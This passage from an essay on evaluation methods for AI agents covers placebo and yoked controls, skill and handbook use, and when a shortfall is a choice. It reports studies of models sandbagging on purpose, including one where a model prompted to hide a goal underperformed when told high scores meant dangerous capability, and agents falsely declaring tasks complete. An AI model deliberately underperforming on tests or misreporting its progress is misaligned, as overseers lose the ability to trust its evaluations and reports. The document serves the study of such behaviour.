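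Panthi and Abdelfattah tested whether the timing of a warning mattered. They gave the same 57 tasks to two DeepSeek models, V4 Flash and V4 Pro, and used one fixed warning: "This result may be unreliable; verify it before relying on it." In one condition, the warning came with the faulty result. In the placebo condition, the program passed on the faulty result without a warning and attached the warning to the next result it classified as sound. It delivered 155 of the 159 delayed warnings, so the conditions differed in timing but hardly at all in the number of warnings per detected fault.

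In another condition, the warning came with every tool result. The table also includes a rerun, which the researchers added after noticing that each warning had contained more than the fixed text.

| Experiment | Warning | List of other tools | V4 Flash, of 57 | V4 Pro, of 57 | Both, of 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | None | No | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Timing | At the detected fault | Yes | 16 | 17 | 33 |
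| Timing | At the next sound result | Yes | 17 | 15 | 32 |
| Timing | At every result | Yes | 20 | 26 | 46 |
| Rerun | None | No | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Rerun | At every result | Yes | 19 | 24 | 43 |
| Rerun | At every result | No | 14 | 16 | 30 |

The models completed one more task with the well-timed warning than with the late one, a difference of 0.88 percentage points (95% interval from −4.39 to 6.14). Panthi and Abdelfattah caution that a test of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. The interval is narrower than that because the two conditions had the same outcome in 103 of the 114 pairs of runs.

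Better timing also had little benefit to increase, because the well-timed warning did not significantly beat no warning for either model in this experiment. It would therefore have failed İşcan's first test. The late warning was only one sound result late, when an agent can still go back. A warning that arrived twenty steps later might have helped much less.

Models did better with warnings on every result, completing 46 tasks compared with 26 without warnings. This doesn't show that more warnings are better, because the timing of the warnings and the tasks they reached changed along with their number. Each model got about 600 warnings in this condition, compared with 80 to 91 when the program warned at detected faults. The constant warnings also arrived at every possible moment and reached the nine tasks in which the program had detected no fault.

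The additional content was a list of alternatives to the tool that had produced the result. None of the 270 tool descriptions named these alternatives, so the agent could not have learned of them elsewhere. With constant warnings, V4 Pro completed 14 tasks that it had failed without warnings. In nine of these, its first move after a warning was to call a tool from the list.

The rerun removed the list but kept the warnings. The models then completed 30 tasks, compared with 29 without warnings. Restoring the list raised the total to 43, a gain of 11.40 points over the bare warnings (95% interval 2.63 to 20.18). Several hundred bare warnings per model had no detectable effect, and the gain depended on the list. Most of the gain came from V4 Pro, since V4 Flash completed only two more tasks with the full warnings than with none. The rerun did not test the list without warnings, so the list may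 work only when a warning draws attention to it.

The late warning also contained a list, so it was a fair placebo for timing but not for content. Its near tie with the well-timed warning is better read as weak evidence that the same help is about as useful one result later. It does not show that a warning's content is unimportant.

### Separating the number of warnings from their timing

The same confusion can arise with any aid that responds to what an agent does. Suppose a harness reminds the agent about the remaining invoices whenever the agent seems to slow down, and coverage is higher than with a reminder after every 40 invoices. The reminders may have come at better moments, or there may have been more of them.

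*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared two schedules of reminders meant to keep a simulated character consistent through a long conversation. One always gave three reminders at fixed points, while the other could give from zero to five, depending on the model's recent behavior. If the two schedules give different results, the comparison alone can't show whether the number of reminders or their timing is responsible.

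A yoked control, like the one that gave agents unrelated feedback messages, would separate the effect of the reminders' timing from the effect of their number. For every run with adaptive reminders, the evaluator adds a partner run on the same task with the same number of reminders at random points. If the adaptive runs do better, the number of reminders can't explain the difference. To test the effect of number, the evaluator can keep the rule for choosing moments but deliver a random half of the reminders it calls for.

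*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) randomizes within each run instead. At every point where an intervention is possible, the agent has an equal chance of getting the intervention or a control. After a failed coding submission, for example, it may get adversarial or neutral feedback. Earlier interventions can change what happens later, but each new assignment is random given the history so far. An evaluator can therefore estimate the effect of one more warning at a given point by comparing runs that reached a similar point with the same number of past warnings. Comparing whole runs by their total number of warnings would still be a mistake, because an agent that keeps working longer reaches more of these points and so gets more warnings.

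## How can one tell whether a model used what it was given?

A placebo separates the content of an aid from its form, but an aid can also fail before its content can affect the work. Suppose the company adds a handbook to the invoice job, with rules for foreign currencies, credit notes and part deliveries. The agent may never open it, may open it and carry on as before, or may follow the rules and still finish no more invoices. The agent had the handbook in all three cases, so an evaluator who wants to measure utilisation has to decide which step to measure.

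### Available, opened, followed, useful

Suppose an agent is asked to check invoices and is given a handbook. The log of a single run shows whether the agent could open the handbook and whether it did, bringing the text into its context. It takes more runs to tell whether the handbook's content changed the agent's actions, and whether it led the agent to check more invoices or check them more accurately, because both depend on what the agent would have done without that content.

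Most research on this question concerns skills. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how such studies are designed and divides the process slightly more finely, into exposure, retrieval, activation, use and outcome. Retrieval, the extra level, covers which skills a search ranks highly. An aid can have an effect without passing through every level. For example, agents often see the names and descriptions of skills in their standing instructions, and these can change what an agent does even if it never opens a skill.

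Many agents leave available skills unopened. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude used a skill in only 16% of runs when its search could find only general-purpose skills. Its success rate across all runs in this setting was 38.4%, 3.0 points higher than with no skills. That gain may not have come from the runs that used a skill, and looking only at those runs is a poor way to find out. If it did all come from them, their success rate rose by about 19 points (3.0 divided by 0.16).

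### What each comparison estimates

The table applies the main distinctions in Zhang's review to the handbook.

| Comparison | What it estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that opened the handbook against runs that didn't | Where the agent tends to open it | Any effect, since the two groups may differ in difficulty |
| Handbook available against no handbook, on all tasks | The effect of supplying it, including the extra text and computation | Which of these produced the effect |
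| One handbook against another | Which of the two to supply | Whether either is better than none |
| Only tasks where the agent opened it, each paired with a run without it | How those tasks went under this procedure | The effect of opening it |
| Opening against not opening, from the same point in a run | The effect of opening it at that point | Whether the agent opens it at the right times |

Pairing runs on the same task controls for differences in difficulty, but Zhang shows with a small example that it can still mislead. Suppose the handbook is useless and every run has a 50% chance of success. Suppose also that the agent opens the handbook only in runs that are going to succeed, perhaps to look up how to file a finished job. All the runs in which it opens the handbook then succeed, while separate runs of the same tasks without a handbook succeed half the time, so the handbook appears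 to add 50 percentage points. Pairing doesn't remove this bias because the selection happens between runs of the same task.

Zhang uses this argument to interpret Cho and Park's study of 17 models. Models could do better on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on tasks where they didn't, yet do worse on the first group than in paired runs of the same tasks with skills switched off. Neither comparison measures the effect of opening a skill, and Cho and Park describe their paired measure as specific to their procedure.

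A cleaner test copies the run when the agent is about to open the handbook. One copy opens it, the other can't, and both continue with the same remaining allowance. Zhang also recommends a condition in which the agent sees the names and descriptions of skills but can't open them. If the title "Rules for part deliveries" is enough to make the agent watch for part deliveries, this condition will show it.

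### Content effects and form effects

With a real resource, a placebo and a condition with neither, the evaluator can calculate two differences:

content effect = score with the real resource − score with the placebo

form effect = score with the placebo − score with nothing

Suppose the agent completes 50% of the invoices with no handbook, 56% with a placebo handbook of the same length and layout, and 71% with the real one. The form effect is 6 percentage points and the content effect is 15. If we compared only the real handbook with no handbook, we would attribute the full 21-point gain to the rules.

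A form effect can also hide a content effect. If the agent completed 50% of tasks with no handbook, 44% with the placebo and 50% with the real handbook, the extra text would have lowered completion by 6 points and the rules would have raised it by 6. Comparing only the real handbook with no handbook would show no difference.

Both the content and the form of real skills can have little effect. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) used guidance on office supplies as a placebo for data-science skills. Agents passed 68.3% of tasks with no skill, 66.9% with the placebo and 67.5% with the real skills. The content effect (real skills minus placebo) was 0.6 points (95% interval −2.2 to 3.4), and the form effect (placebo minus no skill) was −1.4 points (−3.4 to 0.6).

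In 26 combinations of task and model, the agent passed with the real skill and failed with the placebo; in 23, it did the reverse. Such differences can arise even if the content has no effect. If two identical conditions each succeed half the time on every task, independent runs will show a "gain" in a quarter of pairs and a "loss" in another quarter. Zhang therefore treats these counts as descriptions of the runs, and asks for repeated runs of each task before anyone claims that a skill harmed particular tasks.

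Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, measured both effects for 31 published web-development skills. Their agents worked through projects of 20 tasks in order, with two attempts at each task. The placebo was a skill for unrelated tools, within 5% of the real skill's length. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of tasks passed.

| Model | Real skill minus nothing | Form effect | Content effect |
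|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

All four models did worse on average with a skill that two annotators had judged relevant to the project. Yang and Fan conclude that the added length distracted Sonnet and Qwen, while the content misled DeepSeek and GPT-5.1. If so, a shorter skill might help Sonnet and Qwen, and a corrected one might help DeepSeek and GPT-5.1. The conclusion is less certain for GPT-5.1, because the 95% interval for its total loss includes zero (−3.4 to +0.5). The placebo was a working skill for something else, so part of the form effect reported in the table may come from models following the wrong instructions.

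The losses were most reliable on easy tasks, where they ranged from 4.0 to 10.7 points. Yang and Fan suggest that an agent normally recovers from a failed first attempt by changing a simple choice, such as the text on a button, but that a skill that dictates the choice leads the agent to repeat it and fail again. They support this with one worked case. If they are right, these agents were using the skill, and its content made their actions worse.

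A skill's effect on one model also barely predicted its effect on another. Across 117 pairs of skill and project, no correlation between two models exceeded 0.12 in absolute value. Some of that disagreement must be noise, because each pair had only three runs per condition. Still, an evaluator who finds that a handbook helps one model has little reason to assume that it will help another.

Other designs divide an aid differently. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) tested the effects of a skill's name and its procedure separately on logic and mathematics problems. Renaming a skill largely preserved its effect, but putting a different procedure under the original name removed the largest gains. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) rewrote 88 skill documents in four styles, ranging from general principles to checklists, while keeping the content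 roughly constant. The rewrites could still differ in length, order and terminology.

The choice of score can also create an effect. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), a study of a skill for writing code, argues that a placebo of equal length should be a default control. It also recommends testing whether the code works, because a model that grades code against a list of criteria may give higher scores to code that uses the skill's vocabulary. An agent that has read the invoice handbook might likewise write reports that sound more thorough without checking more invoices.

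### Explanations that raised confidence

Text can change how sure a model is without improving its answers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations for forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, and the same two models then judged the forecasts. In the placebo comparison mentioned earlier, the form effect on the judges' accuracy was 0.8 points and the content effect was 2.1 points, and neither was significant. The judges reported more confidence when they had an explanation. Based on the placebo control, the researchers attributed this to the presence of text rather than its content.

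A related experiment from the same study suggests one reason a good explanation may not help. The judges estimated the size of a forecast's error. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the measurements behind the forecast, and 39.2% when they also had an explanation. The explanation restated the same measurements in prose, so it could add little. Similarly, if a handbook repeats the purchase orders, a content effect near zero would not show that the agent had ignored the handbook.

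### A share of the remaining shortfall

A gain of 15 points means something different for an agent that starts at 10% than for one that starts at 80%. One remedy is to divide the gain by the largest gain that was still possible:

(real − blind) / (1 − blind)

The "blind" score is the score without the relevant content. In the handbook example, the placebo is the blind condition, so the result is (0.71 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.34. Supplying the rules closed about a third of the gap between the placebo score and a perfect score.

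Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, used this measure to test whether models that predict the results of clinical trials use the information about the treatment. Each model predicted the difference in outcome between a treated group and a comparison group. A score of 0 means that it did no better than always predicting the average difference, and a score of 1 means that it made no errors. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.570 with the full trial description and 0.462 when Koyun withheld everything that identified the treatment:

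(0.570 − 0.462) / (1 − 0.462) ≈ 0.201

Knowing the treatment removed about a fifth of the model's remaining error (95% interval 0.083 to 0.309), so most of its apparent skill did not depend on being told the treatment. A simpler system trained on past trials scored 0.211 with the treatment shown and 0.297 with it hidden, which means that showing the treatment increased its remaining error by about 12% (−0.12 on the same measure). The 0.211 score alone would have suggested that the system had learned something about treatments.

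Koyun's blind condition replaced the hidden details with a short marker, so it did not match the full description in length. Some of the 0.201 could therefore come from the prompt's form rather than its content, but two further tests make it unlikely that form explains all of it. When Koyun swapped the descriptions of the two groups, Claude's prediction changed sign in 86% of cases. Naming an unrelated drug also led to worse predictions than naming none.

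The measure can also understate use. From the blind description, a language model could still name the class of the hidden drug 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, because it could infer the class from the disease and the measured outcome. The blind score therefore already reflected some knowledge of the treatment. Similarly, an agent that knows ordinary invoicing practice from its training will have a high blind score, and the measure will count only what the handbook adds.

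The ratio can also mislead when scores are near the maximum. An agent that goes from 98% to 99% gets a ratio of 0.5, which looks better than the handbook's 0.34 but may depend on a single invoice. The evaluator should report both scores next to the ratio.

### Why harm can be evidence of use

A correct handbook may fail to help because the agent ignored it or because the agent already knew the rules. Giving the agent a handbook with a wrong rule can distinguish these cases. If the agent ignores the handbook, a wrong rule should do no more harm than a placebo, so if the agent does worse with the wrong rule than with the placebo, the content must have had some influence.

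*Beyond Direct Gains* (He, Dai and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested models on 2,000 undergraduate mathematics problems using concept scaffolds, which are hints about the ideas a problem requires. It compared five conditions: no scaffold, the scaffold's format alone, a helpful scaffold, a misleading one and one with a wrong fact. Each problem had three randomised versions, so the researchers could check whether a gain was stable across them.

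Helpful scaffolds beat the format alone in most of the nine settings, but by an average of only 1.22 points. He et al. treat this as a diagnostic comparison and don't claim it isolates the effect of meaning. The small gain is also weak evidence about whether models used the scaffolds, because a model that already knows a theorem gains little from a reminder. The misleading and wrong-fact conditions are informative in that case, since a model that knows the theorem can still be led away from it.

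*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) made a similar comparison with an agent that operates everyday apps. GPT-5.5 wrote matched pairs of skills, one useful and one harmful, with the same intended scope. On 30 tasks, the agent succeeded 23.0% of the time with no skills, 40.0% with the useful ones and 20.0% with the harmful ones. The 20-point gap between useful and harmful skills suggests that their content mattered. The 3-point drop from no skills to harmful skills is too small to interpret, because it is only about one task in 30 and the paper could not estimate the uncertainty of these figures.

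For the invoice handbook, the best wrong rule is one that causes a recognisable error. The evaluator could change the rule for foreign currencies to use the exchange rate on the delivery date instead of the invoice date. If the agent then gets the foreign invoices wrong by exactly the difference between the two rates, it must have followed the handbook. A general fall in accuracy is weaker evidence, because a strange instruction might also confuse the agent or use up its allowance. If accuracy doesn't fall, the agent may have ignored the handbook, or it may have used it carefully by reading the wrong rule, comparing it with the invoice and rejecting it.

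### Rules the agent would have followed anyway

An agent's actions can match its instructions by coincidence. If the handbook tells the agent to compare each total with the purchase order and the agent does so, it might have done so anyway. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such cases from a test of coding agents. They scored 12 models on 256 rules, such as validating a configuration file after changing it. The rules appeared where agents normally find instructions, including system prompts, project files and skill descriptions.

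To find out what agents do unprompted, Huang and colleagues withheld each rule and ran the tasks with nine models. If at least five of the nine agreed, that settled whether the rule matched or opposed the default behaviour. Against-Prior Accuracy then counts only the rules that oppose it:

Against-Prior Accuracy = against-prior rules followed / against-prior rules with a pass or fail verdict

The count includes every time a run tested such a rule. Ordinary accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% across the models, and Against-Prior Accuracy from 66.1% to 78.6%. Every model scored lower on the against-prior rules, by 5.81 points on average. Among the leading models, Claude Opus 4.7 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.4 points on ordinary accuracy but by only 0.1 on against-prior rules.

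The 5.81-point gap understates the contrast between the two kinds of rule, because ordinary accuracy also includes the against-prior rules. These account for 19,449 of the 37,616 verdicts, or about 52%, so the difference between against-prior rules and all the others is roughly 12 points.

The method's name slightly overstates what it measures. The labels describe what most models in a group of nine did, and the agent under test may have different habits. Only 287 of the 642 rules in the full library have labels that can be traced to a majority of those models. The other labels rely on curation or have no clear origin. Rules that oppose a habit may also be harder to carry out, which would explain part of the gap. A direct test would run the same agent on the same task with and without the rule, then subtract its compliance rate without the rule from its rate with the rule. That difference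 would also correctly account for rules the agent sometimes follows by default.

Grading is another weakness. GPT-5.2 took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and when Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample instead, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of 116 comparable verdicts. The score levels are therefore unreliable. The direction of the gap is better supported, because it also appears in the verdicts that a program reached without a judge, where it holds for all 12 models and averages 13.09 points.

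### Unspent budgets

An agent may also be given an allowance of calls, and the share it uses is easy to measure. But using calls, like opening a handbook, does not by itself show that the agent benefited. If the invoice job needs 240 calls and the agent may make 1,000, an agent that checks every invoice correctly and stops has used 24% of its allowance, and another 200 calls would have been wasted. Low use can be evidence of under-execution only when required work is unfinished, which is why SkillHorizon combined its count of unused calls with a measure of completed goals.

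The unit of the allowance matters even when the work is unfinished. Zhang points out that one call to a stored program can replace several basic actions. An agent with a tool that opens ten invoices at once may do more work in 30 calls than another agent does in 200. The evaluator should compare the remaining allowance with how much this agent would need to process the remaining invoices with its tools.

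A model that spends a large share of its budget hasn't necessarily used it well. In Yang and Fan's experiment, giving models relevant skills raised token use by 72% to 394% while the share of tasks passed fell. Extra spending can also make another aid look better than it is. Zhang describes a study by Hajimiri and colleagues in which an ordinary web agent got 15 steps instead of 10, along with a shortened view of each page. Its overall success rate matched or exceeded those of three systems that learn from earlier tasks, often with fewer total tokens. Most of the gain in success came from the extra steps, while the shortened view mainly saved tokens.

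An evaluator can test whether an agent can use a larger allowance by raising the limit on unfinished jobs and seeing whether coverage rises, as with the doubled time limit in the invoice job.

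## When is a shortfall a choice?

If the company gives its agent a larger allowance or a form to fill in, and coverage rises from 70 invoices to 117, calling the earlier run lazy would conflate three claims. The weakest is that the model could have done more. A stronger claim is that how much work it does depends on reasons or incentives, such as whether somebody will check the result. The strongest is that it withheld work on purpose, meaning it had information that invoices remained and stopped because stopping served some goal.

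A matched-workload control, such as the invoice form, can show that the model could have done more. To show that the model responds to reasons, the evaluator has to change only a reason. Half of the runs might include the sentence "A supervisor will check these invoices again tomorrow", and the other half "Nobody will check these invoices again". Neither sentence should help with the checking or make the request clearer. "Every invoice counts" would be a poor choice, because it would clarify the request for a model that thought the user wanted only a sample checked.

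To conclude that a model stopped on purpose, an evaluator would need to show that it had information that work remained, and that habit, confusion and outside limits don't explain the stop. The evaluator would also need to show that the model stops when stopping would serve the supposed goal and continues when it wouldn't.

A model's ability to do more is weak evidence that it chose not to, because most innocent explanations of a shortfall also allow for spare ability. Someone who leaves the back of a form blank because they never turned it over could have filled it in. Similarly, a model that could process more invoices may stop after 70 because its training favoured short jobs, or because it treats the job as finished.

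### Short answers to long requests

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, make the strong claim but give evidence for the weak one. They gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model three kinds of request: a question about quantum mechanics with several parts, a list of at least eight problems in AI alignment, and a 1,000-word essay. Each model answered in an ordinary mode and in a "detailed" mode, which added an instruction to be as exhaustive and lengthy as possible. The table shows the word counts of the answers they report.

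| Model | Request | Ordinary mode | Detailed mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Quantum mechanics | 313 | 552 |
| GPT-4o | List of problems | 299 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 1,000-word essay | 326 | 988 |
| DeepSeek | Quantum mechanics | 152 | 414 |
| DeepSeek | 1,000-word essay | 130 | 712 |

Every answer in the ordinary mode fell short of the request. GPT-4o left out two of five topics in quantum mechanics and listed five problems instead of eight. Ma and Liu conclude that the models can write long texts but "choose not to unless strongly prompted".

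The essay is the best evidence that a model could have done more, because the request stated the length in both modes. GPT-4o wrote about a third of that length in one mode and nearly all of it in the other. DeepSeek never reached 1,000 words, even when told to write as much as possible, so the comparison shows only that it could write more than 130 words.

The two modes are not a matched control, because the detailed mode changed the temperature as well as the instruction. The requests were the same, but the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, rose from 0 to about 0.7. A cleaner design would test each instruction at each temperature, making four conditions. The question about quantum mechanics set no length, so the added instruction also changes the task. An answer of 552 words is more complete than one of 313 only if it covers the missing topics, and the published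 results give topic coverage only for the ordinary answers.

When GPT-4o was asked to list problems, its answer became slightly shorter when the instruction asked for more. Ma and Liu attribute this to a strong bias towards brevity, but it may also be chance. Either way, this result provides no evidence that GPT-4o could have listed all eight problems. Ma and Liu's automatic score, which looks for expected concepts, gave the five-item answer 0.90 out of 1, so counting the items is the better measure here.

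Even good evidence that a model can do a task doesn't favour choice over habit as the reason it fell short. Ma and Liu suggest that human raters may have rewarded short answers during training. A model trained this way could write 326 words for almost any essay out of habit, whatever the request said. Ma and Liu did not test this explanation, but it predicts the same results as their claim that the models choose to write less.

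In another experiment, closer to the question of withholding, Ma and Liu tested whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct solution than to the one it gives, which would suggest that it had a better answer available. They found no sign of this on a puzzle about two trains, where the log probability was −32.84 for the model's own solution and −52.63 for the reference solution. But the model's own answer was correct, so it had no better answer to withhold. An informative test would need questions that the model gets wrong. Ma and Liu also measured the reference solution under a different prompt, in which the model had to rewrite or verify it.

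### A promise of payment

Economists measure human effort with short chores such as adding numbers or counting zeros, and people often do more of them for higher pay. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts. One prompt did not mention money, one stated that there was no payment, and one promised $0.50 for each correct answer. The other two repeated the statements about payment and added that the model was a human participant.

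This design is much better matched than the comparison of long and short answers. The tasks and settings are the same, and the statement that there is no payment serves as placebo text because it mentions money in the same place without offering any. Average accuracy was 68.1% without payment and 68.6% with it, from 3,680 answers each. The neutral prompt gave 68.5%, and both prompts with a human role gave 68.6%. Large effects in opposite directions don't seem to be canceling out in the average. For most pairs of model and task, the difference was at most two answers out of 20, and the same model often did better with payment on one task and worse on another.

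Belotti and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between language models, and found no significant effect for any prompt. Several of the printed p-values are greater than 1, which is impossible, but the estimates are smaller than their standard errors, so the conclusion doesn't depend on those values.

The researchers go too far when they infer that language models have no "effort margin" and always work at their maximum because each query triggers a fixed computation. A model that reasons in writing performs more computation when it writes more, and how much it writes varies with the prompt. Farmanfarmaian's model, for example, wrote far less when given earlier attempts at a problem. Belotti and colleagues compare accuracy under the five prompts but not the amount of reasoning, so payment could have changed the reasoning without changing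 the score.

The tasks also made extra effort hard to detect. On four of the eight, average accuracy was already between 90% and 100%. On the harder ones, the experimenters limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, and counted anything longer as wrong. A model that reasoned for longer in response to the promise could have scored lower as a result.

More importantly for unfinished work, each task asked for a single answer, so a model could not stop partway through a list of items. An evaluator could add the same two sentences about payment to the 120-invoice job and compare how many invoices the model covers with and without them. If payment again made no difference, other reasons might still matter, since the only incentive tested was a promise of money that the models could not spend.

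### Believing that the work is done

A model can also leave work undone because it mistakenly treats the job as complete. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* studied how well agents track whether a job is complete in simulated customer service. In one run, the task required a customer's connection to reach at least 200 megabits per second, but the agent measured 27.5 and declared the job done.

To measure such errors, the experimenters had agents end each message with a tag naming the stage of the job: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. A program determined the true stage from the state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage in at least 87% of messages sent before they acted and after they finished, but in only 6–12% of messages sent while the work was under way.

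However, most of these errors would make an agent work for too long rather than stop early. For the five models with the worst mid-task results, 82–90% of the wrong tags were for a stage that the agent had already passed, and only 10–18% marked the task as completed too soon. GPT-6 Astra tagged every mid-task stage correctly once the experimenters had removed a wrapper that their parser rejected, but it tagged fewer than half of the finished jobs as completed.

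In a set of scripted tasks, the experimenters withdrew a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The rate of false completion claims rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the tasks were no closer to being finished. Because the experimenters made both changes together, the rise cannot be attributed to either one alone. The models may also have used "completed" to mean that their own part was over, in which case they interpreted the tag differently rather than misjudging the work. The paper draws no conclusion about the models' internal processes.

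These reports are imperfect evidence of what guides an agent's actions. In one run, GPT-5.5 completed the task even though both of its interim reports named a stage it had already passed. When the harness used such reports to close sessions, only 1.6% stopped because the agent claimed completion prematurely. Those tasks were short, so the rate could be much higher for a pile of 120 invoices.

To test for a mistaken belief in the invoice job, the evaluator can copy a run just before the agent submits its final answer, ask the agent in the copy how many invoices remain, and compare its answer with the log. The original run continues without the question, so it isn't affected. If the agent answers "none" when 50 remain, a mistake is the better explanation for the stop. If it answers "50", it had the correct count, which counts against a mistake. That still wouldn't show that it fell short on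 purpose, because it might have thought 70 invoices were enough.

### Scoring worse than a guess

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It worries evaluators because a model with a dangerous ability could pass a safety test by answering questions wrong. On an ordinary exam, a low score looks the same whether the model lacks the knowledge or hides it. A score below chance can be stronger evidence that the model is hiding knowledge.

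Clinicians use below-chance scores to detect people who fake memory loss. Someone who has no memory of a list should pick the right word from two options about half the time. Someone who is right only 20% of the time over many trials must have some information about the answers, because they would have scored higher by guessing. People who fake symptoms rarely score this low, so the test catches few of them, but a score well below chance is hard to explain by ignorance.

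In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the test on three small models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Cacioli used ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, with 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics.

A model that guesses among ten options should get about 50 of 500 questions right. Suppose that it gets 29 right. The probability that a guesser would do this badly or worse is

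*P*(*X* ≤ 29) = Σ C(500, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(500−*k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 29 ≈ 0.0006

Here *X* is the number of correct answers, and C(500, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* questions are right. Testing 12 combinations of model and subject gives 12 chances of a false alarm, so Cacioli divided the usual threshold of 0.01 by 12 to get about 0.0008. A score of 29 has a probability below this threshold, but a score of 30 has a probability of 0.0010, which is just above it.

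Cacioli says the test has high power to detect an accuracy of 6% or less, but this is optimistic at exactly 6%. A model with that accuracy would average 30 correct answers and would get 29 or fewer in slightly under half of tests. An evaluator who expects mild avoidance of the right answers therefore needs more questions.

The models were instructed to underperform deliberately and answer as a much weaker model would. None of the 12 combinations fell below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi largely did not follow the instruction and gave the same answer as before to 61–89% of the questions. Llama did follow it, and its accuracy in psychology, for example, fell from 57.6% to 41.8%. But it did so mainly by favouring two letters, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%, regardless of what those options contained.

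A model that always answers E will be right whenever E is correct, which is about one question in ten. It can underperform badly without using any information about the right answer, so its score falls towards chance but not below it. In physics, Llama's accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points on questions where E was correct, even though it was supposed to do worse.

The test can work with a different instruction. When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4% in economics and Phi's to 3.0% in psychology and economics. Both models therefore had usable information about the correct answers and could avoid them, but a general instruction to underperform did not lead them to do so. Llama's accuracy stayed above 10% in all four subjects even with the least-likely instruction. All three models are small and far from the current frontier, and a more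 capable model might avoid correct answers more effectively.

### Letters and content

In the original experiment, Llama might have preferred E and F because the options in those places were unusually attractive. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by rotating the ten options of each question by a random number of places. This changed the content at every letter but kept the options in the same order relative to one another.

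Llama still preferred E after the answer options were rotated. When instructed to underperform, it chose E for 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% in the rotated order. In the rotated order, it answered 72.1% of questions correctly when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. When it answered normally, its accuracy was 38.0%, and rotation had almost no effect.

The result was less clear for individual questions. Cacioli had decided in advance to call the behaviour position-tracking only if Llama kept the same letter after rotation on more than half of the questions. Llama did so on 37.3%. It followed the content to its new letter on 19.7% and chose something else on the rest, often another letter near E. The overall preference for certain letters was stable, but it didn't determine each answer, so the content still had some influence.

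The 4.3% also shows how the below-chance test can mislead. If the correct answer had been at A for every question, Llama would have scored well below 10%, and an evaluator might have concluded that it was avoiding answers it knew. Its preference for other letters would explain the score just as well. A model that doesn't know the answers can be expected to score 10% only if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, so the evaluator should randomise their positions.

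Cacioli proposes that a sudden preference for a few letters could serve as a warning sign. So far, it has appeared clearly in only one model under an explicit instruction, and nobody has measured how often harmless prompts produce it. A model that underperformed by avoiding the right answers might not show it.

Unfinished work has no chance score to fall below, but the same reasoning can apply to which items a model leaves out. Suppose the evaluator plants errors in six randomly chosen invoices, and the agent skips 50 of the 120, including all six. If its omissions had nothing to do with the errors, this would happen in about 0.4% of runs. Such a result would suggest that something about the faulty invoices affected which ones the agent skipped. The evaluator would still have to rule out a simpler cause, such as the faulty invoices being longer or harder to open.

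### The same questions with something at stake

An evaluator can change what a good score would mean for the model, instead of looking for a score below chance. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.6 this way on a set of data-analysis questions. In the plain condition, the model answered the questions without any added note. In the dangerous-capability condition, each question came with a note that the test was a proxy for dangerous abilities and that a high score would be treated as a sign that the model could sabotage research.

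The researchers prompted Kimi to pursue a goal and hide it from its developers, so a high score could work against that goal. Kimi never sandbagged in the plain condition, but it did so on 43% of questions with the note. In 47% of the runs with the note, its written reasoning expressed doubt about the note and it answered properly. When it treated the note as true, it nearly always sandbagged.

Haroen and colleagues then trained the model on invented documents that presented the note's claims as true. Sandbagging rose from 43% to 96% with the note and stayed at zero without it. The note was unchanged, so the text it added to the prompt can't explain the increase, though a harmless note of the same length would have been a useful placebo in the first comparison. Nor had the training simply damaged the model's ability to analyse data, since it still answered without sandbagging when the note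 was absent.

These results come much closer to showing purpose than a low score does. The model performed worse when a good score threatened its goal, and the effect grew when there was more reason to accept the threat as real. However, both the goal and the concealment came from the researchers' prompt, so the experiment shows that the design can reveal sandbagging but provides little evidence of how often models do this unprompted. The same researchers tested 13 open-weight models without such a prompt and found none that reliably concealed a goal because of oversight.

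An evaluator applying this design to an ordinary model should use questions the model has already answered correctly under the plain condition. A failure under the other condition is then harder to attribute to a lack of knowledge, although choosing questions by a single earlier success introduces a bias. Both conditions should include notes of similar length, and only one of the notes should give the model a reason to do badly.

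The invoice job could use the same pair of conditions. In one, the evaluator would attach a note saying that agents with high coverage will be replaced. In the other, the note would be of equal length and say that coverage does not affect which agent the company uses. Lower coverage with the threatening note would be evidence that the model responds to consequences. The evaluator would also have to check that the model had not read the threatening note as a request to do less.

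### Models trained to stop early

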